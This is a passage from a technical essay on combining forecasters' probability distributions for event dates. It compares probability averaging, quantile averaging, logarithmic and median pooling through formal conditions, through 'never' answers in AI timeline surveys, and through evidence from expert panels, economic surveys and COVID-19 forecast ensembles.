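where p is the probability that the event ever happens and G is the CDF of its date assuming that it does. If the question stops at a horizon such as 2100, p is the probability that the event happens by then, and G covers only the dates up to 2100. The remaining 1 − p is the beyond-horizon mass, which doesn't distinguish "later" from "never". (Forecasting platforms allow for it by leaving the upper end of a date range open.)

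The overall probability reaches q on the date when G reaches q/p. For example, if p is 80%, the overall probability reaches 50% when G reaches 62.5%. If q is greater than p, the overall probability never reaches q, and the quantile is infinite. Everyone's p must refer to the same horizon before an analyst combines them, because the probability that the event "ever" happens is not comparable with the probability that it happens "before 2100".

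### What each rule does with the missing probability

Suppose five forecasters put the chance that an event ever happens at 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%.

Probability averaging needs no adjustment. The combined curve levels off at 71%, the average of the five.

Quantile averaging fails here because the lowest p on the panel caps the combined probability. The last forecaster, whose p is 30%, has an infinite date at the 40% level, so the average date is infinite too, whatever the other four think. The combined curve therefore levels off at 30%, and would still do so if 99 other forecasters were certain of the event. Averaging the logarithms of the waits has the same problem. Averaging speeds, the reciprocals of the waits, has the opposite problem, because the highest p becomes the cap. An infinite wait is a speed of zero, so the combined date stays finite as long as any forecaster's date does,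 and the curve levels off at 95%.

Median pooling, which takes the median of the forecasters' dates at each probability level, gives a finite date at any level that more than half of their curves reach. In this example, the pooled curve levels off at 80%, the median of their probabilities that the event ever happens. With an even number of forecasters, one of the two middle dates may be infinite, which makes their average infinite. Taking the median of the probabilities at each year instead avoids this problem.

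The logarithmic pool can treat "never" as one more possible outcome, but then disagreement about the date makes "never" more likely in the pooled forecast. Suppose Carla now gives the event a 90% chance of ever happening and Dan gives it 30%, and their old curves describe the date if it does happen. The pool gives a 46% chance that the event ever happens, but it would give 66% if they agreed about the dates. Their disagreement about dates reduces the overlap between their densities, and the pool moves the lost probability to "never", although neither of them considers "never" any likelier. The veto is also a problem here, because a gamma or lognormal curve always rises to 100%. If the analyst has fitted one to any forecaster without a separate p, the pool gives "never" zero probability.

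### Combining the dates "if it happens"

Readers often want to know when the event will come if it comes at all. Under probability averaging, the combined p is Σ wᵢpᵢ, and dividing the combined CDF by it gives the combined conditional distribution:

G(x) = Σ wᵢpᵢGᵢ(x) / Σ wᵢpᵢ.

Conditional on the event happening, the pooled distribution is a mixture of the forecasters' conditional curves, with weights proportional to wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is forecaster i's weight and pᵢ is the probability they give the event. Suppose Carla gives the event a probability of 0.9 and Dan gives it 0.3. With equal weights, Carla contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the pooled probability and Dan contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, for a total of 0.6. Carla's dates therefore get 75% of the weight and Dan's get 25%. Carla's dates count for more because the event happening would be evidence for her view, in which it was likely.

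An easy mistake is to average the two values of p, average the two conditional curves with the original equal weights, and multiply the results. The last two columns of the table compare the correct calculation with this one.

| | Carla | Dan | Correct weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it ever happens | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Median wait if it happens, years | 5 | 40 | 7 | 14 |
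| Overall chance within 10 years | 73% | 1% | 37% | 25% |
| Wait until the overall chance is 50%, years | 5.6 | infinite | 31 | 57 |

The mistake lowers the conditional CDF at year x by the covariance between pᵢ and Gᵢ(x), divided by the combined p. It has no effect if people's views on whether the event will happen are unrelated to their views on when. If those who doubt the event will happen also expect it late, as Dan does, the combined dates come out too late. They come out too early if the doubters think it will happen soon or not at all.

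Simulation applies the correct weights automatically. To include "never" in the random sampling that Murphy and colleagues use for LEAP, one would pick a forecaster according to the survey weights, record "never" with probability 1 − pᵢ, and otherwise draw a date from that forecaster's conditional curve. The dates drawn then follow the correct conditional distribution.

An analyst with good reason to average quantiles could pool the values of p first and then average the conditional dates. This keeps the dates finite, but the result is no longer the quantile average of the original forecasts, and the weights for the dates need separate justification.

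### LEAP's question about AGI

LEAP's spring 2026 question had this two-part form. Besides the year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. The quartiles used earlier to compare fitted curves (2039, 2050 and 2065) are conditional on that agreement. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, also gave a median probability of 80%, with a conditional median year of 2047.

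If we treat the experts' figures as one person's forecast, multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional CDF reaches 62.5%, halfway between the 50% and 75% levels. Linear interpolation between those two points puts this in 2057, as does the metalog curve with limits of 0 and 74 years. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast without stating the condition, so someone who read only the heading would think the chance reaches 50% seven years too early.

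The later dates are less certain. The overall chance reaches 75% in 2091 using a straight line and in 2085 using the metalog curve. It doesn't reach 90% before 2100, and we can't tell from the answers whether it ever does.

The event being forecast is also agreement among panelists, which isn't quite the same as AGI existing. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and 90% sure that most of the panel would then agree, should answer 81%. The post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes the reporting of an earlier LEAP question on similar grounds. Panelists had forecast what percentage of the 2030 panel would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress, but the report presented the result as the probability of rapid progress.

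### Why separate medians may not fit together

The 2057 date is only an illustration, because any one expert may not have given both 80% and 2050. The table shows two imaginary panels of three experts each. In both, the median chance that the event happens before 2100 is 80%, and the median chance that it happens by 2050, if it happens, is 50%.

| | Before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
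|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Panel B | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels, but the median overall chance is 40% in panel A and 20% in panel B. The analyst has to multiply each person's two answers before summarizing them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* similarly calculates a ratio for each respondent to find how much of the risk of global catastrophe experts attribute to AI. It does not rely only on the two medians, which were 10% for an AI-related catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause.

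Contradictions can also come from the individual forecasts, not only from taking medians. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and experts debated long-run risks. In a survey of 78 superforecasters after the tournament, the median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The median could fall only if some of them gave 2100 a lower probability than 2070, so they must have contradicted themselves or read the two questions differently.

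The tournament also shows how a question's format can hide doubt about whether an event will happen. Superforecasters' median probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, leaving about a quarter for later or never. On a separate question about a less demanding kind of advanced AI, forecasters gave 5%, 50% and 95% dates, with medians of 2035, 2060 and 2120. A forecaster who thought that event had only a 75% chance of ever happening could not have given a finite 95% date.

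### How surveys have treated "never"

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked 170 people for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Two people ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. The paper gives these counts but leaves the "never" answers out of its medians and means.

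Leaving out the people who named no year hardly affects the 50% date, but it matters more for the 90% date, where the published median of 2075 covers only those who named one. If all 170 people answered, counting the 28 who named no year as infinitely late would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the named years.

Ticking "never" for 90% means that the event's probability never reaches 90%, not that the event will never happen. At least 21 of the 28 people who ticked it named a year for 50%, so they gave the event at least a 50% chance of ever happening. If everyone answered all three parts consistently, 142 people had a p of at least 90%, 21 had one between 50% and 90%, 5 between 10% and 50%, and 2 below 10%. The panel's average p was then between 82% and 96%. An analyst could have reported this range without fitting any curves.

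Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, let respondents enter any number of years and read answers above 5,000 as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer. All 15 gave it for AI that can do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, but only 5 gave it for narrow AI systems that together can do half of those tasks. Some confirmed in comments that they meant "never" or "impossible". The researchers discarded these answers because they couldn't analyse them numerically. But median pooling, which they were using, can include a person who thinks the event is impossible as a CDF of zero at every date. Discarding such answers makes the combined forecast earlier, especially for the hardest milestones.

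In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) had respondents choose from a list of years ending in 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". The median 90% dates were 2109 for AI experts and 2118 for robotics experts. No respondent could name a year after 2100, so the answers show only that both medians fall after 2100. Walsh calculated the specific years by interpolating between the two nearest dates, and these depend on whatever date stood in for "after 2100".

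When a survey asks for a single answer, the share of people who choose "never" is not a probability. Walsh cites a 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni in which 25% of 80 leading AI researchers said that superintelligence would never arrive. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of 123 people at a 2006 conference said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely might choose "never" or a distant date, depending on how they read the question.

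The next table shows how much the treatment can matter. Seven forecasters give 50% dates of 2032, 2036, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2080, and two more say "never".

| Treatment of "never" | Mean date | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 2049 | 2045 |
| Replace it with 2200 | 2083 | 2050 |
| Replace it with 5000 | 2705 | 2050 |
| Replace it with 100 million years from now | about 22 million years away | 2050 |
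| Keep it as infinite | infinite | 2050 |

Dropping the answers assumes that the two doubters would have answered like everyone else. Replacing them with any far-off date leaves the median at 2050, but the mean then depends almost entirely on the date the analyst picked, as it did for ESPAI's FAOL answers. Under probability averaging, a far-off date does little harm as long as the fitted curve stays close to zero until then. Capping the answers at the horizon is worse, because recording "not before 2100" as "in 2100" treats a doubter as certain that the event will have happened by then.

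### What to report

A date forecast that may total less than one should come with the following:

- The event and every condition attached to it. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, states its dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Turning such dates into an overall forecast requires the probability that the condition holds and a forecast for the case where it doesn't.
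- The horizon, the combined probability that the event happens by then, and whether the rest means "later", "never" or either.
- Overall probabilities for several years.
- Overall quantiles, with "not reached by 2100" in place of a date wherever the curve levels off too soon.
- Conditional dates, if readers need them, with "if it happens" next to every figure and each forecaster weighted in proportion to their p.
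- The number of "never" answers at each probability level, and what the analyst did with them.
- Whether the analyst combined each person's answers before summarizing the panel, or summarized each question separately.

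## Checking which formal conditions a pooling rule meets

A second way to compare pooling rules is to list the properties that a sensible rule should have and check which rules have them. This method needs no record of past forecasts. But no rule has all the properties, and some of the properties are less desirable than they look.

Below, Pᵢ(A) is forecaster i's probability for an event A, and P(A) is the pooled probability. The event can be a deadline, such as "by 2040", or another kind of event, such as "during the 2040s".

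### Unanimity and the event-by-event condition

*Unanimity* has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, if the forecasters all give the same distribution, the pool is that distribution. Probability averaging, quantile averaging, median pooling and the logarithmic pool all meet the weak form. In the strong form, if every Pᵢ(A) equals p, then P(A) = p, even if the forecasters disagree about everything else. The logarithmic pool fails the strong form, since it gave a 16% chance by 2030 when Ana and Ben both said 10%.

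Quantile averaging meets the strong form for deadlines but not for other events. Suppose one forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the 2030s and another spreads it evenly over the 2050s. The quantile average spreads it evenly over the 2040s, a decade that both forecasters ruled out.

Under the *event-by-event condition*, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that forecasters gave to that event:

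P(A) = G(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)), where the function G may differ between events.

Probability averaging meets this condition and quantile averaging doesn't, even when the question is only whether the event happens by a given date. Carla and Dan gave 81% and 4% for the event happening within 10 years, and their quantile average gave 16%. Suppose Dan keeps his 4% but spreads the other 96% evenly over the two years after the 10-year mark. The quantile average then gives 75% for the event happening within 10 years, although neither forecaster's 10-year probability has changed. Probability averaging gives 42% in both cases.

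A closely related condition, *consistency when outcomes are merged*, requires that pooling detailed forecasts and then adding up the outcomes give the same answer as adding up first and then pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* gives an example of two people who both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. The logarithmic pool gives no rain 51.5% when applied to all three outcomes, but 50% if heavy and light rain are merged first. Its failure to meet this condition is also why it gave Carla and Dan a 10% chance within 5 years, while the geometric mean of their odds at 5 years gave 6%. McConway proved in 1981 that this condition is equivalent to the event-by-event condition.

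### Why these conditions lead to probability averaging

Aczél and Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, probability averaging with fixed weights is the only pooling rule that meets both strong unanimity and the event-by-event condition.

1. Take two separate outcomes, A and B. If everyone gives B zero, "A or B" is exactly as likely as A, so both events must use the same function G. Swapping A and B shows that B uses it too.
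2. Pooled probabilities have to add up. If a and b are the lists of the forecasters' probabilities for A and B, then G(a + b) = G(a) + G(b).
3. The only functions that do this and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, Σ wᵢaᵢ. Unanimity about a certain event makes the weights add up to one.

A rule that squared the average probability would not be additive. If everyone gave two mutually exclusive outcomes, A and B, 30% and 20%, their pooled probabilities would be 9% and 4%, which sum to 13%, but "A or B" would get 25%. When there are only two possible outcomes, additivity requires only that their pooled probabilities sum to 100%, so other rules also meet it, including the geometric mean of odds.

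The theorem is weaker for dates than it first appears. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, point out that deadlines are nested, since "by 2040" is part of "by 2050". If the analyst requires the event-by-event condition only for deadlines, the pooled probability just has to rise from 0 to 1 without falling. Even the squared average meets this requirement, as do the median of the probabilities at each year and the geometric mean of the odds at each year.

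These rules fail the condition only when it also covers events such as "during the 2040s". Suppose three forecasters give that decade 10%, 40% and 5%. Median pooling can give it 10% or 25%, depending on how much probability each forecaster put on earlier years. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (2017), Dietrich and List argue that nobody should want the condition to hold for every event involving a number. They give the example of a number lying more than 37 from the nearest prime, and say it would be artificial to judge that event's probability while ignoring what people think about other events.

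### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose everyone learns that some event E has occurred. The analyst could update each forecast and then pool the results, or pool first and then update. *External Bayesianity* is the condition that both orders give the same answer. If T is the pooling rule, then

T(P₁, …, Pₙ)(A | E) = T(P₁(· | E), …, Pₙ(· | E))(A).

For a date forecast, the most common new evidence is that time has passed and the event hasn't happened. The table shows Carla and Dan's combined chance that the event happens within 10 years of the original forecast, given that it hasn't happened in the first 5.

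| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 23% | 33% |
| Quantile averaging | 13% | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool | 26% | 26% |

Updating multiplies each forecaster's density by the likelihood of the evidence, L(x), and then by a constant that makes the total probability one. Carla's constant is 2, because she loses half her probability, while Dan's is barely above 1. In a product, these constants combine into one factor, which disappears when the analyst rescales the pool. The likelihoods combine into L(x) raised to the sum of the weights, which is L(x) if the weights add up to one. In a sum, Carla's constant doubles her density while Dan's leaves his almost unchanged, which changes their relative contributions.

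Genest showed in 1984 that essentially only the logarithmic pool meets this condition. His theorem covers rules in which the pooled density at each date depends, apart from rescaling, only on the forecasters' densities at that date. The forecasters' constants can take almost any values, so they must always factor out, and only products of powers allow that.

Probability averaging can pass the test if the weights change too. Elkin and Pettigrew prove Raiffa's result that the weights must change in proportion to the probability each forecaster gave to the evidence, as they do for dates "if it happens". Carla gave 50% to five years without the event and Dan gave 99.5%, so their weights become one third and two thirds, and both orders give 23%. Elkin and Pettigrew think the weights should change this way because a forecaster who expected what happened has earned more trust, so they don't regard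 the failure as a serious objection to probability averaging.

If the weights must stay fixed, the conditions conflict. Strong unanimity and the event-by-event condition require probability averaging, but Madansky proved in 1964 that averaging meets external Bayesianity in general only if one forecaster has all the weight. Genest also showed that two appealing conditions on group rationality lead to a consensus that ignores all but one opinion. Genest and Zidek reviewed the results of this period in 1986.

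### Keeping events independent

If every forecaster considers two events independent, one might want the pool to treat them as independent too. In symbols, if Pᵢ(A and B) = Pᵢ(A)Pᵢ(B) for every i, then P(A and B) = P(A)P(B).

Suppose Carla gives each of two unrelated inventions an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, and Dan gives each 20%. Their chances for both inventions are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. But the average for each invention is 50%, and 50% of 50% is only 25%. With weights w and 1 − w, the difference is always

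w(1 − w)(P₁(A) − P₂(A))(P₁(B) − P₂(B)).

It is zero only if one person has all the weight or the two agree about at least one of the events.

Elkin and Pettigrew consider this failure serious because it can cost a group money. In their example, Bill and Sue average their probabilities for a coin toss and for rain, and still treat the two events as independent. A bookmaker buys four bets from them, one on each combination of outcomes, for $947.50 in total. One of the bets must pay $1,000, so Bill and Sue are certain to lose $52.50. However, they lose only because they quote prices from two inconsistent sets of probabilities. If they had priced all four bets using the averaged probabilities of the combinations, the prices would have totaled $1,000.

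The dependence can also be reasonable. If the first invention arrives early, that is evidence that Carla understands the subject better than Dan, so the second should seem more likely too.

Elkin and Pettigrew list the logarithmic pool as failing to preserve independence, which is correct if the condition covers every possible pair of events. But the pool does preserve independence between two separate dates that every forecaster considers independent. Each forecaster's joint density is then the product of one density for each date, and the logarithmic pool of such products is also a product.

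### Keeping the shape and ignoring the scale

*Vincentization Revisited* (Genest, 1992) characterizes quantile averaging, starting from the property that it keeps the shape of a location-scale family. The link is easiest to see when the combined date at each probability level p is a function H of the forecasters' dates at that level. If forecaster i's dates are aᵢ + bᵢQ₀(p), the combined dates must have the form A + BQ₀(p). H must therefore change linearly whenever the forecasters' dates do, for any shifts aᵢ and stretches bᵢ. This makes H a weighted sum of the forecasters' dates plus a constant, and weak unanimity removes the constant and makes the weights add up to one.

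The logarithmic pool preserves some distribution shapes, including the normal curve, but not all. Quantile averaging preserves every shape, but when the panel has an odd number of members, it is the only one of the four rules whose result depends on the scale used for the quantity.

### Each rule as the closest distribution

Another way to justify a rule is to show that its result is as close as possible to the forecasters' distributions overall. The answer depends on how one measures distance. One common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

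KL(f‖g) = ∫ f(x) ln(f(x)/g(x)) dx,

which is zero when the densities f and g are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, and Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, note that minimizing it can produce either the linear or the logarithmic pool.

| Total to minimize | Result |
|---|---|
| Σ wᵢ ∫ (F − Fᵢ)² dx | Probability averaging |
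| Σ wᵢ KL(fᵢ‖f) | Probability averaging |
| Σ wᵢ KL(f‖fᵢ) | Logarithmic pool |
| Σ wᵢ ∫ (Q − Qᵢ)² dp | Quantile averaging |
| Sum of the areas between F and each Fᵢ | Median pooling |

The first and fourth rows hold because the ordinary average of a set of numbers minimizes the total squared distance to them. The integral in the fourth row is the squared *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must move along the time axis to turn one distribution into the other. The last row holds because a median minimizes the total absolute distance.

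For the second row, let m be the probability average of the densities. The part of the total that depends on f is −∫ m ln f dx, which is smallest when f = m. For the third row, let g be the logarithmic pool. The total equals KL(f‖g) plus a constant, so it is smallest when f = g. The direction of the divergence also explains the logarithmic pool's veto, because KL(f‖fᵢ) is large when the pool gives probability to dates that a forecaster considers nearly impossible. KL(fᵢ‖f) is instead large when the pool gives little probability to dates that a forecaster considers likely.

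These results don't settle which rule to use, because the analyst still has to choose the distance. Elkin and Pettigrew present a theorem that provides a stronger argument. For a broad class of accuracy measures, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate than the group's probabilities if and only if the group's probabilities aren't a weighted average of the members' probabilities.

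The same reasoning applies to dates scored by CRPS. Carla expects a mixture with 60% of the weight on Dan's distribution to score about 1.2 years better than the quantile average, and Dan expects it to score about 0.5 years better. It would be odd to present the quantile average as their joint opinion when both would prefer the mixture. The argument is weaker if the aim is the best prediction, because both may be wrong about which forecast will score better.

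### Rules against conditions

The table assumes fixed weights that add up to one, more than one forecaster with a positive weight, and an odd number of forecasters for median pooling.

| Condition | Probability averaging | Quantile averaging | Logarithmic pool | Median pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity about the whole distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity about a deadline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
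| Unanimity about any event | Yes | No | No | No |
| Event-by-event, deadlines only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Event-by-event for all events, or merging outcomes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same result updating before or after | No | No | Yes | No |
| Two separate dates stay independent | No | Handles one date at a time | Yes | Handles one date at a time |
| Keeps any shared shape | No | Yes | No | No |
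| Same result on any scale | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Elkin and Pettigrew's conditions largely overlap with these, and they found one approach that meets all of theirs, which is to keep the set of individual forecasts without combining them. But one extreme forecaster can then widen the reported range to 1%–99%.

### Which conditions matter for a date

The event-by-event condition for deadlines is useful when readers will quote the chance by a particular year, because it ensures that this figure changes only when someone changes their probability for that deadline. But if forecasts are noisy estimates of one shared distribution, the rest of each curve is also evidence about that figure. When Dan moved most of his probability to just after the 10-year mark, he gave some reason to think his 4% was too low.

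Consistency when outcomes are merged matters if the answer options vary between surveys, because without it, splitting "after 2050" into several periods could change the pooled chance of the event by 2050. External Bayesianity matters for an annual survey. An analyst who resets the weights to equal each year gives Carla the same weight after five years without the event as before. Preserving independence matters when someone adds up the durations of several stages, but not for a forecast of a single date. Preserving shape matters only if there is a reason to think the shape is right.

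Even unanimity can be the wrong condition to require. Suppose two forecasters both start at 10%, and each then finds separate evidence that triples the odds. Both report 25%, so a rule that meets unanimity also gives 25%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would say 50%.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, use a different test, called coherence. A pooling rule passes if there is any situation in which the forecasters all use their own information perfectly, sometimes disagree, and the pool is the correct distribution given all their forecasts. Probability averaging fails whenever every forecaster has a positive weight. If the average were always correct, Carla would have to expect Dan's probability to equal hers on average, and Dan would have to expect the same of Carla's, which is possible only if they never disagree. Similarly, *Combining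 Information from Multiple Forecasters* reports that means of single-number predictions based on different information are "almost never" efficient. But Gneiting and Ranjan think coherence has limited practical relevance, because real forecasters hardly ever use their information perfectly.

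## Comparing the rules on past forecasts

Which rule forecasts best depends on how real forecasters err, and we can't learn that from formal conditions. Researchers have compared the rules on forecasts from expert panels and on forecasts of economic growth, epidemics, weather and financial risk, and reached conflicting conclusions. Much of the conflict seems to arise because forecasters were far more overconfident in some studies than in others.

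### Growth and inflation

The best-known result in favour of quantile averaging comes from *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, in which Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both averages on forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists about US growth and inflation. The averaged probabilities were overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others, and the quantile average did better in both.

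Quantile averaging gives a narrower forecast than probability averaging, so it should do better when the averaged probabilities are too wide. More surprisingly, it also did better when they were already too narrow, which Lichtendahl and colleagues attribute to the quantile average's shape. The individual economists must have been even more overconfident in those cases, because averaging probabilities widens the typical forecast and makes its centre more accurate. So probability averaging doesn't always do better when forecasters are overconfident.

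In *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts*, Busetti compared quantile averaging with probability averaging and the logarithmic pool, using simulations and data on Italian GDP and euro-area inflation. The rules differed most when the individual forecasts were biased, and quantile averaging then seemed better overall. This fits the noise argument for quantile averaging, since probability averaging widens the combined distribution when forecasts are biased in opposite directions.

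The weights can also vary across the distribution, so that a model that predicts recessions well gets more weight in the lower tail. Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2022), in *Quantile density combination*, did this for US GDP growth, and their combination beat the commonly used ones.

### Cooke's 49 expert panels

Cooke found nearly the opposite for expert judgement. His data come from 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006, on subjects ranging from ice sheets to political violence. Besides the questions of interest, the experts in each study answered between 7 and 21 calibration questions from their own fields, for which the true values were known.

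In the usual version of Cooke's test, experts state their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four ranges. A calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in these ranges. If pⱼ is the expected share in range j, sⱼ the actual share and N the number of questions, the test statistic is

2N Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ).

For a calibrated expert, this approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That gives a p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which Cooke calls *statistical accuracy*. On ten questions, an expert with two true values below the 90% range, two above it and the rest split evenly around the median gets a p-value of 0.10, which passes at the 5% level. With three below and three above, the p-value is 0.002.

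Only 140 of the 530 experts (26%) passed. Cooke then applied the same test to three combinations of their forecasts.

| | Probability averaging, performance weights | Probability averaging, equal weights | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies rejected at the 5% level | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Studies rejected at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Mean statistical accuracy | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Mean informativeness | 1.01 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
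| Typical relative error of the median | 38% | 43% | 63% |

*Informativeness* measures how concentrated a distribution is compared with a broad background distribution. Distributions from quantile averaging were about twice as informative as those from equal-weight probability averaging, but were too often wrong.

However, the test is poor at detecting distributions that are too wide. If a pooled forecast is so wide that all ten true values fall inside its 90% range, five on each side of the median, its p-value is 0.55. Rejecting forecasts this wide at the 5% level would take 38 questions, and no study had more than 21. The few rejections of probability averaging therefore show that it wasn't badly overconfident, but not that it was well calibrated.

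Cooke corrects for this by multiplying statistical accuracy by informativeness. On that combined score, performance weighting came first in 40 studies, equal-weight probability averaging in 5 and quantile averaging in 4. Between the two equal-weight rules, probability averaging scored higher in 33 studies and quantile averaging in 15, with one tie, based on the scores Cooke lists for each study.

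It would have been hard to predict which 15. The number of experts, the number of questions and the informativeness of the most confident expert were only weakly correlated with the quantile average's accuracy. Cooke compares two panels in which some experts' ranges didn't overlap and the average expert was about equally informative. Quantile averaging had a statistical accuracy of 0.45 in one panel and about 2 in 10 billion in the other, while equal-weight probability averaging scored 0.70 and 0.88. The difference between the panels came from where the true values fell relative to the experts' ranges.

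The quantile average's median missed by an average of 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for equal-weight probability averaging. A few enormous misses must account for most of that average of 1,472. Averaging the logarithms of the quantiles, instead of the quantiles themselves, might have prevented some of them.

### Weighting experts by performance

Cooke's performance weights are proportional to the combined score, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. Suppose one expert has an accuracy of 0.4 and an informativeness of 1, and another has 0.002 and 2. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.004. The second expert is twice as informative, but so poorly calibrated that the first would get 99% of the weight even without the cut-off.

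The table's comparison is biased towards performance weighting, because Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and to score the result. He refers readers to separate studies that test the weights on questions not used to set them. The weights also depend on very few answers. In the ten-question example, an expert's accuracy, and so their weight relative to the others, falls by a factor of more than 50 if six values fall outside the 90% range instead of four.

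### Why the economists and Cooke disagree

Cooke's main test measures only calibration, whereas a score such as the CRPS also rewards sharpness. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since probability averaging also won more often on his combined score.

The forecasters were also in different situations. The economists repeatedly forecast the same two quantities and see the results. They follow the same published data, so their forecasts probably overlap a good deal. Cooke's experts faced varied questions, the ranges within a panel sometimes didn't overlap at all, and three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test. Cooke warns that cherry-picked studies can support very different conclusions and that reliable conclusions need a large set of studies. His evidence is broader than the economists', which comes from one survey.

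### Weekly forecasts of COVID-19

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many research teams each week and supplied a combined forecast to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) tested ways of combining these forecasts over the period up to March 2022. Teams forecast each state's reported cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, giving 7 quantiles for cases and 23 for deaths. The score was an approximate CRPS calculated from these quantiles.

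All of the hub's methods combined values at each quantile level. The results therefore help an analyst choose between means and medians, and between equal and learned weights, but not between quantile averaging and probability averaging.

With equal weights, the median usually had a better average score and a better worst case than the mean. In most weeks the two were close, but the mean sometimes failed badly because one team had submitted an extreme forecast. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's data showed a spike in deaths that officials later reassigned to earlier dates, and some models' forecasts were far off. The hub had already switched from means to medians in July 2020.

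Outliers affect probability averaging too, mainly by widening the combined distribution. Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model to their simulated epidemics, with a transmission rate well above the others. Dropping the highest and lowest probability at each value before averaging improved the forecast of the worst week in 69% of simulated outcomes. Median pooling extends this trimming until only the middle probability, or the average of the middle two, remains.

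Ray and colleagues also tried learning the weights. They scored each model over the previous 12 weeks, kept the best ten and gave model m a weight proportional to

exp(−θ × model m's score relative to a simple baseline).

When θ is zero, the weights are equal. Each week the researchers set θ to the value that would have worked best over the same 12 weeks. They used only the data available at the time, because training on figures that included officials' later corrections would have given the learned weights an unfair advantage.

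The learned weights did better than equal weights for both cases and deaths until April 2021, while the researchers were still developing the method. They then stopped changing the method and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021. It still did better for deaths, where a few models were consistently good, and it beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. It did much worse for cases, where its average score was more than 2,000 cases worse than the equally weighted median's.

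In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid rise in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Its learned weight rose just as its accuracy fell, and the same thing happened with a different model in the Omicron wave. Deaths were easier to predict because they follow cases, so case counts gave models an early sign of a turn. The hub adopted learned weights for deaths in November 2021, and two months later it began limiting the weight of any one model.

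The combined forecasts of deaths were well centred but too narrow, and those of cases tended to be too low. Human forecasters seem to be worse calibrated. Bracher, Koster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to forecast*, note that experts' epidemic forecasts have repeatedly been strongly overconfident, and warn that quantile averaging can then be a disadvantage. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* reports that individual models tended to capture less than half of the pooled forecast's uncertainty. That fits with overconfidence but doesn't prove it, because the pooled forecast may have been too wide.

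In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng compared probability and quantile averaging on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. Each was better in some parts of the distribution, and the advantage shifted gradually from one part to the next. They therefore propose averaging along lines that fan out from a fixed point. If the point is at the bottom right of the graph, the lines are horizontal for the lowest probabilities and become vertical for the highest. Their results support the method, but the analyst needs past outcomes to decide where to put the point.

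### Neural networks and financial risk

The clearest evidence for quantile averaging comes from forecasts that differ only by chance. Schulz and Lerch trained three types of neural network many times each from different random starting points, then combined between 2 and 40 forecasts from networks of the same type. One type produced a bell curve, another a flexible quantile function and the third a histogram.

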